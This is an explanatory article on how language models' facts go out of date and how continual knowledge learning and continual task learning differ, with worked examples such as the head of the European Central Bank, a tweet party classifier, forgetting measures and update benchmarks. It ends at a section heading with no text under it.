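# Updating a language model's facts versus keeping it good at a task: continual knowledge learning and continual task learning

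## What goes out of date in a language model, and what does retraining put at risk?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a passage or fill a gap in it, and it uses these predictions to produce answers, summaries and translations. Its developer trains it on a large body of text that ends at some date. The model stays the same as the world changes after that date, so some of the facts it reproduces stop being true, and the material people give it to work on becomes less like the examples it learned from.

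Researchers treat continual knowledge learning and continual task learning as separate problems. The first updates a model's facts, usually by training it on new text. The second keeps a model good at a task, or a series of tasks, by training it on new examples. Either kind of training can make the model worse at things it already did well, and much of the research is about limiting that damage.

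### Where the facts and the skills are

Everything a language model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets most of them. The training program takes a passage of ordinary text, hides a word, has the model predict it, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over billions of words.

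A language model picks up facts from its training text without anyone entering them. If enough of that text says Dante was born in Florence, training adjusts the parameters so that "Florence" becomes the most likely ending for "Dante was born in". Researchers can test for the fact with a probe, which is a question or fill-in sentence that the model must complete without looking anything up. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly without any training on such sentences. This definition is narrow, but it lets researchers count the facts a model knows.

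Fine-tuning comes afterwards and works by the same small adjustments. The data are now examples of a task, usually inputs paired with the wanted outputs, such as a restaurant review and its star rating. *Time Waits for No One!* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual order: pretraining on a general collection, optional further pretraining on text closer to the intended use, then fine-tuning. Unless the developer takes special steps, all of these stages adjust the same numbers. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reviews several techniques that can edit one chosen fact or thousands. To use them to update a model with a year of news, someone must first list the facts that need changing.

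### A central banker and a tweet

Two examples recur throughout. In the first, a model has to name the head of the European Central Bank. Jang and colleagues used T5, a model with 737 million parameters whose pretraining data came mainly from a web crawl of April 2019. Mario Draghi ran the bank then, and Christine Lagarde succeeded him that November. The researchers continued the pretraining on 221,779 news articles from May 2020 to April 2021. After each of four passes through the articles, they had the model complete a sentence about who heads the bank. With ordinary further pretraining, it answered Draghi after the first and fourth passes, and named two people who never held the post after the second and third. The researchers also tested a modified version, in which they froze the part of the model that reads the input and added a small new part beside it. This version answered Draghi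 after the first pass and Lagarde after the other three. Jang and colleagues chose their examples from cases where the modified version finished with the right answer, so this one illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how often it occurs.

The answer is about to change again. Lagarde will step down on 7 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB leadership shake-up to begin as Lagarde announces her departure in 2027* (2026). Euro zone leaders backed Spain's Pablo Hernández de Cos to succeed her on 26 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Eurozone leaders back Spain's Hernández de Cos for ECB presidency* (2026). A model that answers "Lagarde" in December 2026 is right, but the same answer will be wrong in late February 2027, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

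The second example is a classifier that guesses from a single tweet whether a US politician is a Republican or a Democrat. Luu and colleagues collected tweets that politicians wrote between 2015 and 2020 and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for this task. One tweet in the collection, by a Democrat, complains that Trump "didn't merely fiddle while the planet burned".

In this task, labels that were correct in 2015 are still correct, because Luu and colleagues left out politicians who changed party. But new tweets mention new people and disputes, and the balance between the parties also shifted. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that learned in 2015 to favor Republican when the wording was ambiguous would favor the less common party in 2020.

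Temporal misalignment is a gap in time between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Over five years, it lowered the party classifier's F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both false labels and missed ones, by as much as 40 points. A classifier that predicts the star rating of Yelp reviews lost about one point over a similar period. Older training data evidently does little harm to a task whose material stays the same.

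### How old a model is when it comes out

For most models, developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the pretraining data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The model catalogue LLM Reference dates the model's announcement to 3 September 2026, four months after that cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so a later release does not necessarily bring later facts. None of these models could have learned from its pretraining text that Lagarde would announce her departure in October.

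A model's knowledge also doesn't end sharply at its cutoff date. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a smaller model, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered.

Test results at least partly fit that explanation. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) asked eight models questions drawn from each day's news and found that accuracy declined both before and after the cutoff. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and by more than 18% a year afterwards. GPT-3.5 showed almost no such difference, so only some models decline much faster after their cutoff.

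### What further training can damage

Pretraining a new model from scratch on up-to-date text would fix both kinds of ageing, but it takes a great deal of compute. Continuing to pretrain an existing model takes far less. Jang and colleagues, for example, used a set of news articles roughly 1/750 the size of the web text used to pretrain T5.

Retraining risks catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier knowledge or skill when a model trains on something new. Before training on the news articles, T5 correctly filled in 24.2% of the probes about facts that no later text could contradict, such as birthplaces. After ordinary further pretraining on the articles, it filled in 12.9%. When asked for the native language of the French actress Yvonne Monlaur, the model answered "French" after each of the first two passes, "Khmer" after the third and "Malaya" after the fourth. It is unlikely that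 any article gave her a different native language. Training on other sentences probably changed weights that the model needed to recall this fact.

Skills can suffer in the same way. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which training a model on one new task after another weakened its general ability, instruction following and safety training. It also cites evidence that part of the measured loss is superficial, meaning that the model no longer answers in the form the task requires but still has the underlying knowledge, which can be recovered with little effort.

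Retraining involves a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what was learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn what is new. The trade-off appeared when Jang and colleagues ran ordinary further pretraining on a tenth of their news articles at several learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the model. At the lowest rate, T5 got 19.2% of the unchanging facts right and 13.6% of a set of recent ones. At a rate a hundred times higher, it got 11.2% of the unchanging facts and 18.8% of the recent ones.

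Three families of remedy try to improve on that bargain. (Hou and colleagues count a fourth, for methods that alter the direction of each adjustment so that it interferes less with earlier tasks.)

Regularization adds a penalty whenever new training moves a parameter away from its old value. In the classic versions, the penalty is heavier for parameters that mattered most to earlier learning. This requires estimating which parameters those are, which is very hard to do for the facts in a pretrained model.

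Replay mixes some of the earlier training data into the new. It suits tasks well, because an old labelled tweet is still a correct example. It suits facts less well, because a sample of the old web text covers only a small fraction of what the full text contained, and some of that sample will be outdated, such as statements that Draghi runs the European Central Bank.

Parameter expansion freezes all or part of the original model and adds new parameters to learn the new material. The version of T5 that answered "Lagarde" uses this method. The drawback is that the model keeps growing, in this case by 36 million parameters with every round of updating.

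How much forgetting a developer should expect today is less clear than the T5 figures suggest. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six openly available models of one to eight billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Five of the six improved even on questions about events before the cutoff, and average scores on thirteen standard tests barely changed. The researchers attribute this to overlap between web crawls. Some 60 to 70% of the addresses in a new crawl had appeared in earlier ones, so the new data included a good deal of replay without anyone deliberately adding it. Jang and colleagues, by contrast, trained only on recent news and made four passes over it.

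The averages hide changes on individual questions. OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most, went from wrong to right on 26% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9%. Some of these changes must be luck, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. Still, a model can lose many particular facts while its average stays the same.

### Why not let the model search?

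Many chatbots can now search the web, which seems to make retraining unnecessary. In this method, called retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. If the input includes a recent article about Lagarde, "Lagarde" becomes the probable answer without any change to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues consider leaving the original model unchanged the great advantage of retrieval. It therefore causes no forgetting, and it works even with models whose parameters are not public.

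Jang and colleagues knew of retrieval systems in 2021 but still wanted to update the parameters, mainly because what a model has stored can conflict with what it retrieves. They cited work by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi in which models gave false answers even when given the updated text, and work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which larger models did so more often. They also objected that retrieval either needed manual intervention while the model was running or suited only certain tasks. This second objection matters much less now that models issue their own searches. But something still has to trigger a search. If a user asks for a letter to the head of the central bank, and the model assigns a very high probability to "Draghi", it may write the letter without looking anything up.

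Retrieval is less useful for the party classifier, because no article states which party wrote a given tweet. A search could explain an unfamiliar name in the tweet, but the classifier needs recent examples to link this year's phrases to the parties.

Daily Oracle, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, shows more directly what search can repair. The researchers had a language model write about 31,500 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, each about an event the article reported. They then tested models in three conditions. With no outside text, average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, about what random guessing would achieve, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. In the second condition, the models received five retrieved articles, all published at least a day before the event. Recent articles generally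 helped, but accuracy still declined over time, and Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its cutoff than with none. In the third condition, the models received the article that contained the answer. Accuracy then came close to 90%, though for most models it still declined somewhat for later events.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had become outdated and that retrieval cannot fully make up for it. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The second condition tests forecasting, because the retrieved articles came out before the event, and forecasting is much harder than looking up who heads a central bank. The third condition resembles an ordinary successful search, and the models mostly answered correctly. The remaining decline could come from harder questions rather than outdated models, because the researchers held each model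 fixed while the questions changed from year to year. Luu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the test data and varying the age of the training data. Accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs, which is suspicious. Dai and colleagues suspect that training collections hold too much text from before that date. They may be right, but their experiment cannot distinguish that explanation from the questions getting harder. The strongest models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

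They left it to later work to test whether continued pretraining could counter the decline. Öncel and colleagues have since tested this on the same benchmark. Without being given any articles, their six updated models gained between 1.2 and 6.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff. These gains are small compared with the gain from giving a model the right article when the search finds it.

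## How does updating a model's facts differ from keeping up with a task?

Further training changes some of a model's old answers, and whether a change is good depends on what the training was for. The training was meant to change T5's answer from "Draghi" to "Lagarde", but it also did damage by changing the model's answer for Yvonne Monlaur's native language from "French" to "Malaya". A definition of either problem therefore has to state which old answers the model should keep.

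### Old text and new text

Jang and colleagues, who introduced the term continual knowledge learning, define it by comparing two bodies of text. D₀ is the original pretraining text, and D₁ is newer and ideally much smaller.

A time-invariant fact, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, is in D₀ and nothing in D₁ can contradict it, so the model should keep it. An outdated fact, such as the head of the European Central Bank, is one on which D₀ and D₁ conflict, so the model should replace its old answer with the one in D₁. A new fact, such as the winner of the 2020 US election, is only in D₁, so the model should add it.

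Adding a date can make a changeable fact time-invariant. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" has had several right answers, but Jang and colleagues count "Cristiano Ronaldo played for ___ in 2010" as time-invariant because no later transfer can change it.

The groups depend on the texts rather than on the world. If a town elects a new mayor and no article in D₁ mentions it, the old mayor's name does not count as outdated, and no method could correct it from D₁. The groups also change with each round of updating, so "Lagarde", the replacement answer in one round, will become the outdated answer in a later one.

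D₁ doesn't mark which facts have changed. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that a method that learns from new text has to work out which facts to update and which to leave alone. *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a faster version of the problem, in which statements arrive in a stream. The model trains on each statement only once, and the researchers question it at every step.

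### Labelled examples in stages

The usual definition of continual task learning uses labelled data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of T tasks, each with a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a tweet, and y is the wanted output, such as a party. The goal is to find one set of parameters with the lowest total loss over all the tasks, L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T, where each loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the wanted ones. This is difficult because the tasks come one after another. In Hou and colleagues' version of the definition, the developer has restricted access to the earlier data, or none.

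This definition covers two different situations. In the first, a model learns a series of different tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), for example, describes training a model to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then to answer biology questions. The developer wants the model to keep all three skills. In the second, the model has a single task whose data change over time, as with the party classifier.

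For a drifting task, the total loss is a questionable objective. It weights tweets from 2015 as heavily as tweets from 2020, but a classifier used in 2021 needs to do well on tweets from 2021. Its performance on old tweets matters only if someone wants to label an archive. Old examples are still useful for training to the extent that they resemble future ones.

"Continual task learning" is a descriptive label for both situations, but researchers more often use narrower terms. Chen and colleagues use the term "continual fine-tuning". In *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish continual instruction tuning, which uses instructions paired with good responses, from continual end-task learning, which prepares a model for particular applications. They leave both out of their survey, which is about expanding what models know, because both mainly teach skills.

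| | Continual knowledge learning | Continual task learning: a series of tasks | Continual task learning: one drifting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Facts about the world | The task itself | The inputs, the mix of labels, or the right label for an input |
| Training signal | Raw text, with no sign of which facts changed | Labelled examples of each task | Labelled examples from each period |
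| What the model must keep | Time-invariant facts and general ability | Every earlier task | Patterns that still predict the label |
| What it must overwrite | Outdated facts | Usually nothing | Patterns that no longer hold |
| Best possible reference model | One that has the latest answer for every fact | One trained on all the tasks together, if they are compatible | One trained on plenty of data from the period of use |
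| Typical failure | An old answer survives, or an unrelated fact disappears | An earlier task gets worse | The model applies last period's patterns |

### When is it best to train on everything at once?

Researchers often judge continual learning methods against a model trained on every task's data at once, which they treat as the best result those methods could achieve. Jang and colleagues argue that this ideal does not apply to updating facts.

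Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, work out when it holds for tasks. Their condition is that at least one parameter setting reaches the lowest possible loss on every task at once. That setting also minimizes the weighted sum of the task losses, for any positive weights. A setting that misses the minimum on one task cannot make up for it elsewhere, because no other task's loss can go below its own minimum. So whatever the positive weights, only settings that are ideal for every task reach the lowest sum.

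If one parameter setting is ideal for every task, a model could in principle learn the tasks in sequence and forget nothing. After each task, the learner would keep every setting that is ideal for all tasks so far, and choose only among those when the next task arrived. Nobody can compute this set for a real language model, which is why Peng and colleagues call their learner "ideal". If no shared setting exists, any model must fall short on at least one task.

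Joint training is also not always best in practice. In *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022) gave image models a series of tasks, each of which taught the model to ignore one class of alterations to a picture. Training on the tasks in turn often gave better results than training on them together. Joint training is conventionally treated as the ideal for tasks, and it often is, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

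Outdated facts violate the condition outright. Take an invented agency whose director, Adler, has just given way to Brandt. The combined text contains 100 undated sentences that begin "The director of the agency is". Of these, 96 are old and end in "Adler", and 4 are new and end in "Brandt". If the model gives Adler a probability of q and Brandt a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on these sentences is

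−0.96 ln q − 0.04 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.96. The best-fitting model answers "Adler", and its loss is about 0.17. A model that gave Brandt a probability of 96% would be right about the world, but its loss would be about 3.09, some eighteen times higher. A larger model would not help, because the wrong answer is the one that fits the text.

The weights on the old and new sentences now determine the answer, though they made no difference for compatible tasks. With joint training, the model answers "Brandt" only if each new sentence counts more than 24 times as much as an old one. Training on the four new sentences alone would push the model towards "Brandt", so updating in sequence can work better than joint training when a fact is outdated.

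Real text is less stark than this, because articles contain clues such as "former director" and the imbalance shrinks as people write more about the new director. Dhingra and colleagues note that web collections hold more recent documents than old ones. Still, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the pretraining text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. A model sometimes prefers the old answer even when it has learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on facts for which they could produce the newer answer when the prompt included a cue about time. Without the cue, they preferred the older answer in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases, and the smallest model had the lowest rate.

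Jang and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They tested a replay method called Mix-Review, which reduces the share of old text as training goes on. With this method, T5 correctly filled in 6.5% of the probes about outdated facts, compared with 10.2% after ordinary further pretraining. Conflict between old and new text may explain some of that gap. But replay also lowered the score on new facts, which have no older answer to conflict with, from 3.8% to 2.9%. Some of the loss probably came from using part of the training for old text.

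Replay did not cause this harm in the streaming experiments of Wu, Shi and colleagues. A smaller T5 answered 23.3% of questions correctly with Mix-Review and 21.4% without it. When the researchers removed repeated facts from the stream, the scores were 15.4% with Mix-Review and 15.1% without it. These scores do not separate replacing an old answer from learning a new one, so they don't refute Jang and colleagues either. The argument is about training a model from scratch on all the text together, and none of these experiments did that.

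The argument is sound, but it applies to any contradictory data. Joint training suits time-invariant and new facts because they have no conflicting answers. Data for a drifting task can conflict over time, just as an outdated fact conflicts with its replacement. The balance between the parties in the tweets reversed between 2015 and 2020, so a classifier trained on both years together, without dates, would learn a compromise that is wrong for each year.

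### Putting dates on the text

Adding dates to facts keeps old and new ones from conflicting. For example, one model can fit both "In 2018 the director was Adler" and "In 2020 the director was Brandt." Each outdated fact becomes what Jang and colleagues call a time-invariant fact, so updating the model only requires adding new facts.

Dhingra and colleagues tested this idea with T5. They trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018, putting a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of each input. They trained a second copy on the same articles for the same number of steps, but without the prefix. They then tested both models on fill-in sentences whose answers changed between 2010 and 2020. The model trained with the prefix had an F1 score of 28.2, compared with 26.6 for the model trained without it. The model trained with the prefix gave Jerome Powell, who had taken over in 2018, as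 the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the other model gave Janet Yellen.

This gain is surprisingly small, given that the undated model had no information about which year a sentence described. Model size may partly explain it, since a dated model has more separate facts to memorize. The prefix made no real difference in a version of T5 with 110 million parameters, but it added 2.1 points in one with 11 billion.

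Dates helped more when the researchers updated the models. They trained the models further on articles from 2019 mixed with older ones. The undated model learned the new material but got worse on the earlier years. The dated model lost very little on those years as long as the 2019 articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. After 10,000 further steps on an even mixture, it matched a dated model trained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

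Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. An article's publication date is a rough guide to its contents, since an article from 2018 may discuss the 1990s or an election due the following year. Like all the others, the model trained on dated text failed to predict any answer that changed after its training period. It could only repeat its latest answer, so it still needed training on new text.

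*TiMoE* (2025) describes a later design in which separate parts of the model are trained on text from different periods. For a question about a particular year, the system switches off the parts trained on later text. On the researchers' own benchmark, it scored about 3% higher than models of similar size that were given the date only in the question, and it gave fewer outdated answers.

### Facts, language and labels

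People often say that data "drifts" without specifying what has changed. The right answer to a question may change, as it did when the central bank got a new head. The language may change, as people adopt new names or give old words new meanings. Before 2020, for example, "corona" in a tweet usually meant the beer rather than the virus. The relation between input and label may also change, so that the same input should get a different output.

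New vocabulary changes p(x), how often each input occurs, and a new relation between input and label changes p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. The definition by Chen and colleagues requires only that p(x) differ from one task to the next. Hou and colleagues describe each task by the joint distribution p(x, y), which covers both kinds of change.

Both kinds of change affected the party classifier, through new names and the changed balance between the parties. Financial forecasting is a purer example of a change in the relation. In one experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model reads the annual reports that US companies file with their regulator and predicts whether each company's share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Some ways of describing risk and growth predict prices only for a while, for example before Covid but not after it.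 The correct prediction for the same paragraph can therefore be "up" in one year and "down" in another.

Raw text from the new period can teach a model new names and facts. But it would be a poor way to teach the model how a report's wording now relates to prices, because the reports do not contain the later prices. Teaching that relationship requires recent labelled examples.

The kinds of change also overlap. Dhingra and colleagues imagine a user who asks which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected. A search finds a passage saying that "Iota" caused $564 million of damage in Nicaragua. If the model's training data never used Iota as the name of a hurricane, the model may fail to connect the passage with the question. It lacks a name as much as a fact, and that gap can make it fail at a reading task that has not changed.

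### Cases on the border

In closed-book question answering, a model answers from its parameters without consulting documents. The training data look like a task's, with questions as inputs and answers as labels. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses this format to train models on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tests facts that stayed the same. The model must replace some old answers and keep others, so this is continual knowledge learning despite its format. The format complicates testing, however. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that much of fine-tuned models' improvement in closed-book question answering comes from overlap between the training and test questions.

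In domain-adaptive pretraining, a developer continues pretraining a model on raw text from a field such as medicine or law. The method is the same as for updating facts, but the purpose is to make the model better at work in that field, and the new text need not contradict anything the model learned before. It becomes a case of knowledge updating only where the field's facts have changed, as when a court overturns a precedent.

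Editing a single fact has the same aim as replacing an outdated one, but someone has to supply the question and the new answer. Wang and colleagues list four criteria for a successful edit. Suppose an edit changes the head of the European Central Bank to Lagarde. The model must give the new answer to the edited question (reliability) and to paraphrases of it (generalization). It must also keep its answers to unrelated questions unchanged (locality) and draw the consequences of the edit, for example that the head of the bank is now French rather than Italian (portability). These criteria would suit any update of facts. Wang and colleagues rate editing as precise but unsuited to large amounts of data, and continual learning the other way round.

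A code library is the hardest case. If its developers rename a function in version 3, the old name is wrong in version 3 but still right in version 2. The model has to keep both names and choose between them. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) includes a benchmark, VersionExec, built on functions whose name, behavior or availability differs between versions. The researchers ran the generated code under a particular version of the library and excluded any task whose solution worked in both the old and new versions.

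Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. They compared scores on functions that stayed the same throughout with scores on functions that appeared, disappeared or changed. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, scored 5 to 10 points lower on the functions that had changed. Some of the errors were calls that would have been correct in another version. *RustEvo^2* (2025) found a similar pattern in the programming language Rust. Models tend to use older functions even when the newer ones came out before the models' knowledge cutoff. The paper attributes this to older patterns appearing more often in the training data, much as in the case of Adler and Brandt.

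Cipollone and colleagues added the version number to the prompt, much as one might add a date to a question about news, but the models' accuracy in completing code did not measurably improve. They attribute the models' confusion to training text that mixes versions without labeling them. If they are right, a date or version in the question helps only if the model learned to connect such labels with the text during training, as the dated T5 did.

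The result is weaker than it sounds, though, because unchanged functions outnumbered changed ones by about five to one in the code-completion task, and a version number cannot help with a function that is the same in every version. An average over both would hide most of any benefit from the version number. Cipollone and colleagues also report that documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but they added a description of the wanted function with its name removed, so some of that gain must have come from telling the model which function the programmer needed.

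### Sorting by stage or by kind of change

Surveys of the field mostly sort methods by the training stage at which they apply. Chen and colleagues divide them into continual pretraining, continual fine-tuning and continual alignment, which adjusts a model to people's preferences as these change. Wang and colleagues use similar stages, then sort by what the model should learn: facts, a specialist domain, a language or users' preferences. Hou and colleagues sort by stage, by what drives the update, and by whether it changes the model's parameters or something outside them, such as a stored memory.

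*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, which appeared in July 2026, proposes sorting by how the world changes instead. In change across "space", the model meets a new domain or task. In change over "time", the task stays the same while the data move, and this takes three forms. The first is slow trends, such as those in yearly financial reports, where the model should keep what stays true from year to year. The second is discrete changes of fact, where the model should rewrite the affected answer and leave everything else alone. The third is change caused by the model's own actions. For example, a model working in an email program might create a label, rename it, and then have to apply it under the new name.

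Sorted by training stage, teaching a model about Lagarde counts as continual pretraining if the developer uses news articles, and as fine-tuning if the developer uses questions and answers. Under the July proposal, both are a change of fact. Sorting by stage also groups a new task and a drifting task together as fine-tuning, whereas the proposal puts them on different axes.

The stage of training determines what data and computing power a developer needs, but the kind of change is a better guide to which old answers the model should keep. The proposal also reports tests of eight methods on a single small model, which lend this view some support because no method did well under every kind of change.

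The new categories have problems too. The proposal uses Covid to illustrate the shifting patterns in its slow-trend example, but Covid was an abrupt break. The renamed function also doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. If the model replaced its old answer, as the proposal recommends for changes of fact, its code would fail in every project that still used version 2.

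## How can one tell whether a model's facts have been updated?

A single right answer is weak evidence that an update worked. If a model names Lagarde as head of the European Central Bank after training, a tester also needs to know whether it named Draghi before, whether it still accepts Draghi as an answer, and whether it has forgotten facts that haven't changed, such as where Dante was born. A good test starts from a list of facts with their old and new answers, and compiling that list takes most of the effort.

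### Searching the old text

For their 2021 benchmark, Jang and colleagues drew on LAMA, an existing collection of fill-in sentences built from templates such as "X was born in Y". They kept 28 types of fact whose answers they judged could not change, and left out types such as "X works for Y". They also removed sentences whose answer overlapped with the subject's name, because a model could copy the answer from the name. This left 17,474 sentences, which they called InvariantLAMA.

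Changed facts took much more labor to collect. A program wrote questions from one of the recent news articles, and a crowd worker picked the question that asked for the most recent information and turned it into a fill-in sentence. T5 then filled in the blank. One of eleven hired annotators searched C4, the web text on which T5 had been pretrained, for evidence that T5's answer was right and, if there was none, for any other answer. If C4 contained an answer that differed from the article's, the fact was outdated, and the sentence went into UpdatedLAMA. If C4 contained no answer, the sentence went into NewLAMA. If C4 contained the article's answer, the annotator discarded the sentence. The process yielded 924 outdated facts and 797 new ones.

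The search produced some errors. UpdatedLAMA gives Luis Enrique as the old answer for the manager of Chelsea, a job he has never held. For "___ was the governor of New York at the time this article was written", the old answer is Martin Van Buren, who held that office in 1829. The new facts include the name of bitcoin's founder, although people had been crediting Satoshi Nakamoto online for about a decade by 2019. When an annotator finds nothing in a huge web crawl, the fact may still be there in words the annotator didn't search for.

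### Facts lost per fact gained

Jang and colleagues condense the results into one number, the ratio of forgotten to updated and acquired knowledge, or FUAR. For a single update it is

FUAR = max(0, F) / (max(0, U) + max(0, A)),

where F is the fall in the score on time-invariant facts, U the rise on outdated facts and A the rise on new facts. Each score is the percentage of sentences that the model completes exactly. A ratio of zero means that the score on old facts did not fall, and lower is better.

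Ordinary further pretraining roughly halved T5's score on InvariantLAMA, and it raised the scores on UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA from starting points of only 1.62% and 1.88%. The ratio is therefore

(24.17 − 12.89) / ((10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)) = 11.28 / 10.44 = 1.08.

The researchers interpret this as the number of time-invariant facts a model forgets for each new or updated fact it learns. On that interpretation, T5 lost about one old fact for every fact it gained. Counting sentences gives a much higher ratio. T5's score fell by 11.28 points on 17,474 sentences, which is a net loss of about 1,970 sentences. It gained 79 sentences in UpdatedLAMA and 15 in NewLAMA, so it lost about 21 sentences for each one it gained.

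Neither figure gives the true number of facts lost for each one gained. The count depends on how many sentences the researchers collected, and FUAR gives a percentage point the same weight on every set. Equal weights would be right only if there were equal numbers of time-invariant, outdated and new facts in the world. A year of news changes few facts compared with the number that stay the same, so 1.08 probably understates how many facts T5 lost for each one it gained.

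The three sets also differ in difficulty. The model must get every token (a word or part of one) in an answer right, and answers average 1.3 tokens in InvariantLAMA but about nine in the other two. New facts also tend to be more detailed. For example, Tim Walz is an answer in both UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, but the model must name who "is the governor of Minnesota this year" in the first and the governor "calling for the evacuation of St. Paul" in the second.

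The choice of sentences can change the ratio a good deal. Jang and colleagues also report results by F1, which here gives credit for partly right answers, and their ratio for ordinary pretraining is then 0.68. Their scores produce that number only if NewLAMA-Easy, a larger and looser set of 11,177 sentences, replaces NewLAMA. With NewLAMA, the ratio is 0.99.

FUAR also ignores any improvement on old facts. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-2, one replay method raised the score on InvariantLAMA from 38.11% to 38.93%, but its ratio was zero, the same as if the score had not changed. Losing 0.3 points to gain 1 also gives the same ratio as losing 3 to gain 10, so the ratio doesn't show how much a model learned. FUAR can rank training methods on the same sentences, but the three separate changes are more informative.

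### Comparing two copies of Wikipedia

Hand-made test sets go out of date, as do the models they test. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the annotators with a program that compares monthly copies of Wikipedia. The training text consists of new articles and new or altered sentences in existing ones. Between August and September 2021, this text came to 347 million tokens, out of 4.6 billion in the whole English Wikipedia.

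The test facts come from Wikidata, a companion database that stores facts as triples such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). The program also compares two monthly copies of Wikidata. It labels a triple from the newer copy "unchanged" if the older copy also has it. It labels the triple "changed" if the older copy has the same first two elements with a different third, or has no triple with those first two elements.

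The first month's comparison produced 1,209,272 candidate changes, each a triple of subject, relation and object. The program kept the 2,329 whose subject had an article in the new training text and whose object appeared in that article. It then removed triples in which the subject or object contained the other's name, or the object was longer than five words, and limited how often any one subject, relation or object could recur. This left 1,776 changes. Later months yielded between 1,358 and 1,982.

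The filtering makes sense, since a model cannot learn a change that is missing from its training text. But it leaves an unrepresentative sample, made up only of changes that volunteers recorded in both Wikidata and Wikipedia, in short and matching words. A model could do well on these changes and still miss most of what happened that month.

Many of the surviving facts may not reflect changes in the world. If a volunteer adds the birthplace of a long-dead painter to Wikidata in September, the program labels it "changed", though the fact is old and the model may have learned it years ago. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their program ignores deletions, which editors use to remove many false statements. The "changed" group also mixes outdated facts with new ones and omits the old answers, so the test cannot show whether a model has stopped giving them. *TiC-LM* (2025),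 a later benchmark, extends the comparison to 61 months, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each month.

### Perplexity and answers

Jang and colleagues scored these facts by perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model gave each token a probability of 1%. After GPT-2 trained on the first month's changes, its perplexity fell from 365 to 284 on changed facts and rose from 386 to 409 on unchanged facts. For changed facts, the probability per token rose only from about 0.27% to 0.35%, a smaller gain than the fall in perplexity suggests. The perplexities are so high partly because each test string is just the three parts of a triple joined together, which isn't normal English.

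Perplexity can also improve greatly without changing the model's answer. Suppose Brandt has replaced Adler as director of the invented agency, and an update raises the probability of "Brandt" from 1% to 40% and lowers that of "Adler" from 95% to 55%. If each name is one token, the perplexity of "Brandt" falls from 100 to 2.5, but the model still answers "Adler".

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tracked both measures during training. They trained three models on recent versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles related to 100 people and places, and after each pass asked ten questions about each. Perplexity fell steadily, but factual recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, rose and then fell. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, recall peaked at 49% after the second pass in the best runs, then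 dropped within a few more passes. A developer who watched only perplexity would have kept training past the point where recall was highest.

They also gave the models the right article along with each question. OLMo's recall was then 64% for entities that its pretraining text mentioned often and 61% for rarer ones, compared with 56% and 42% at its best after training. The shortfall from 100% that remains even with the article comes from the questions, the scoring or the model's reading, so better updating would probably not remove it.

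### Does the old answer survive?

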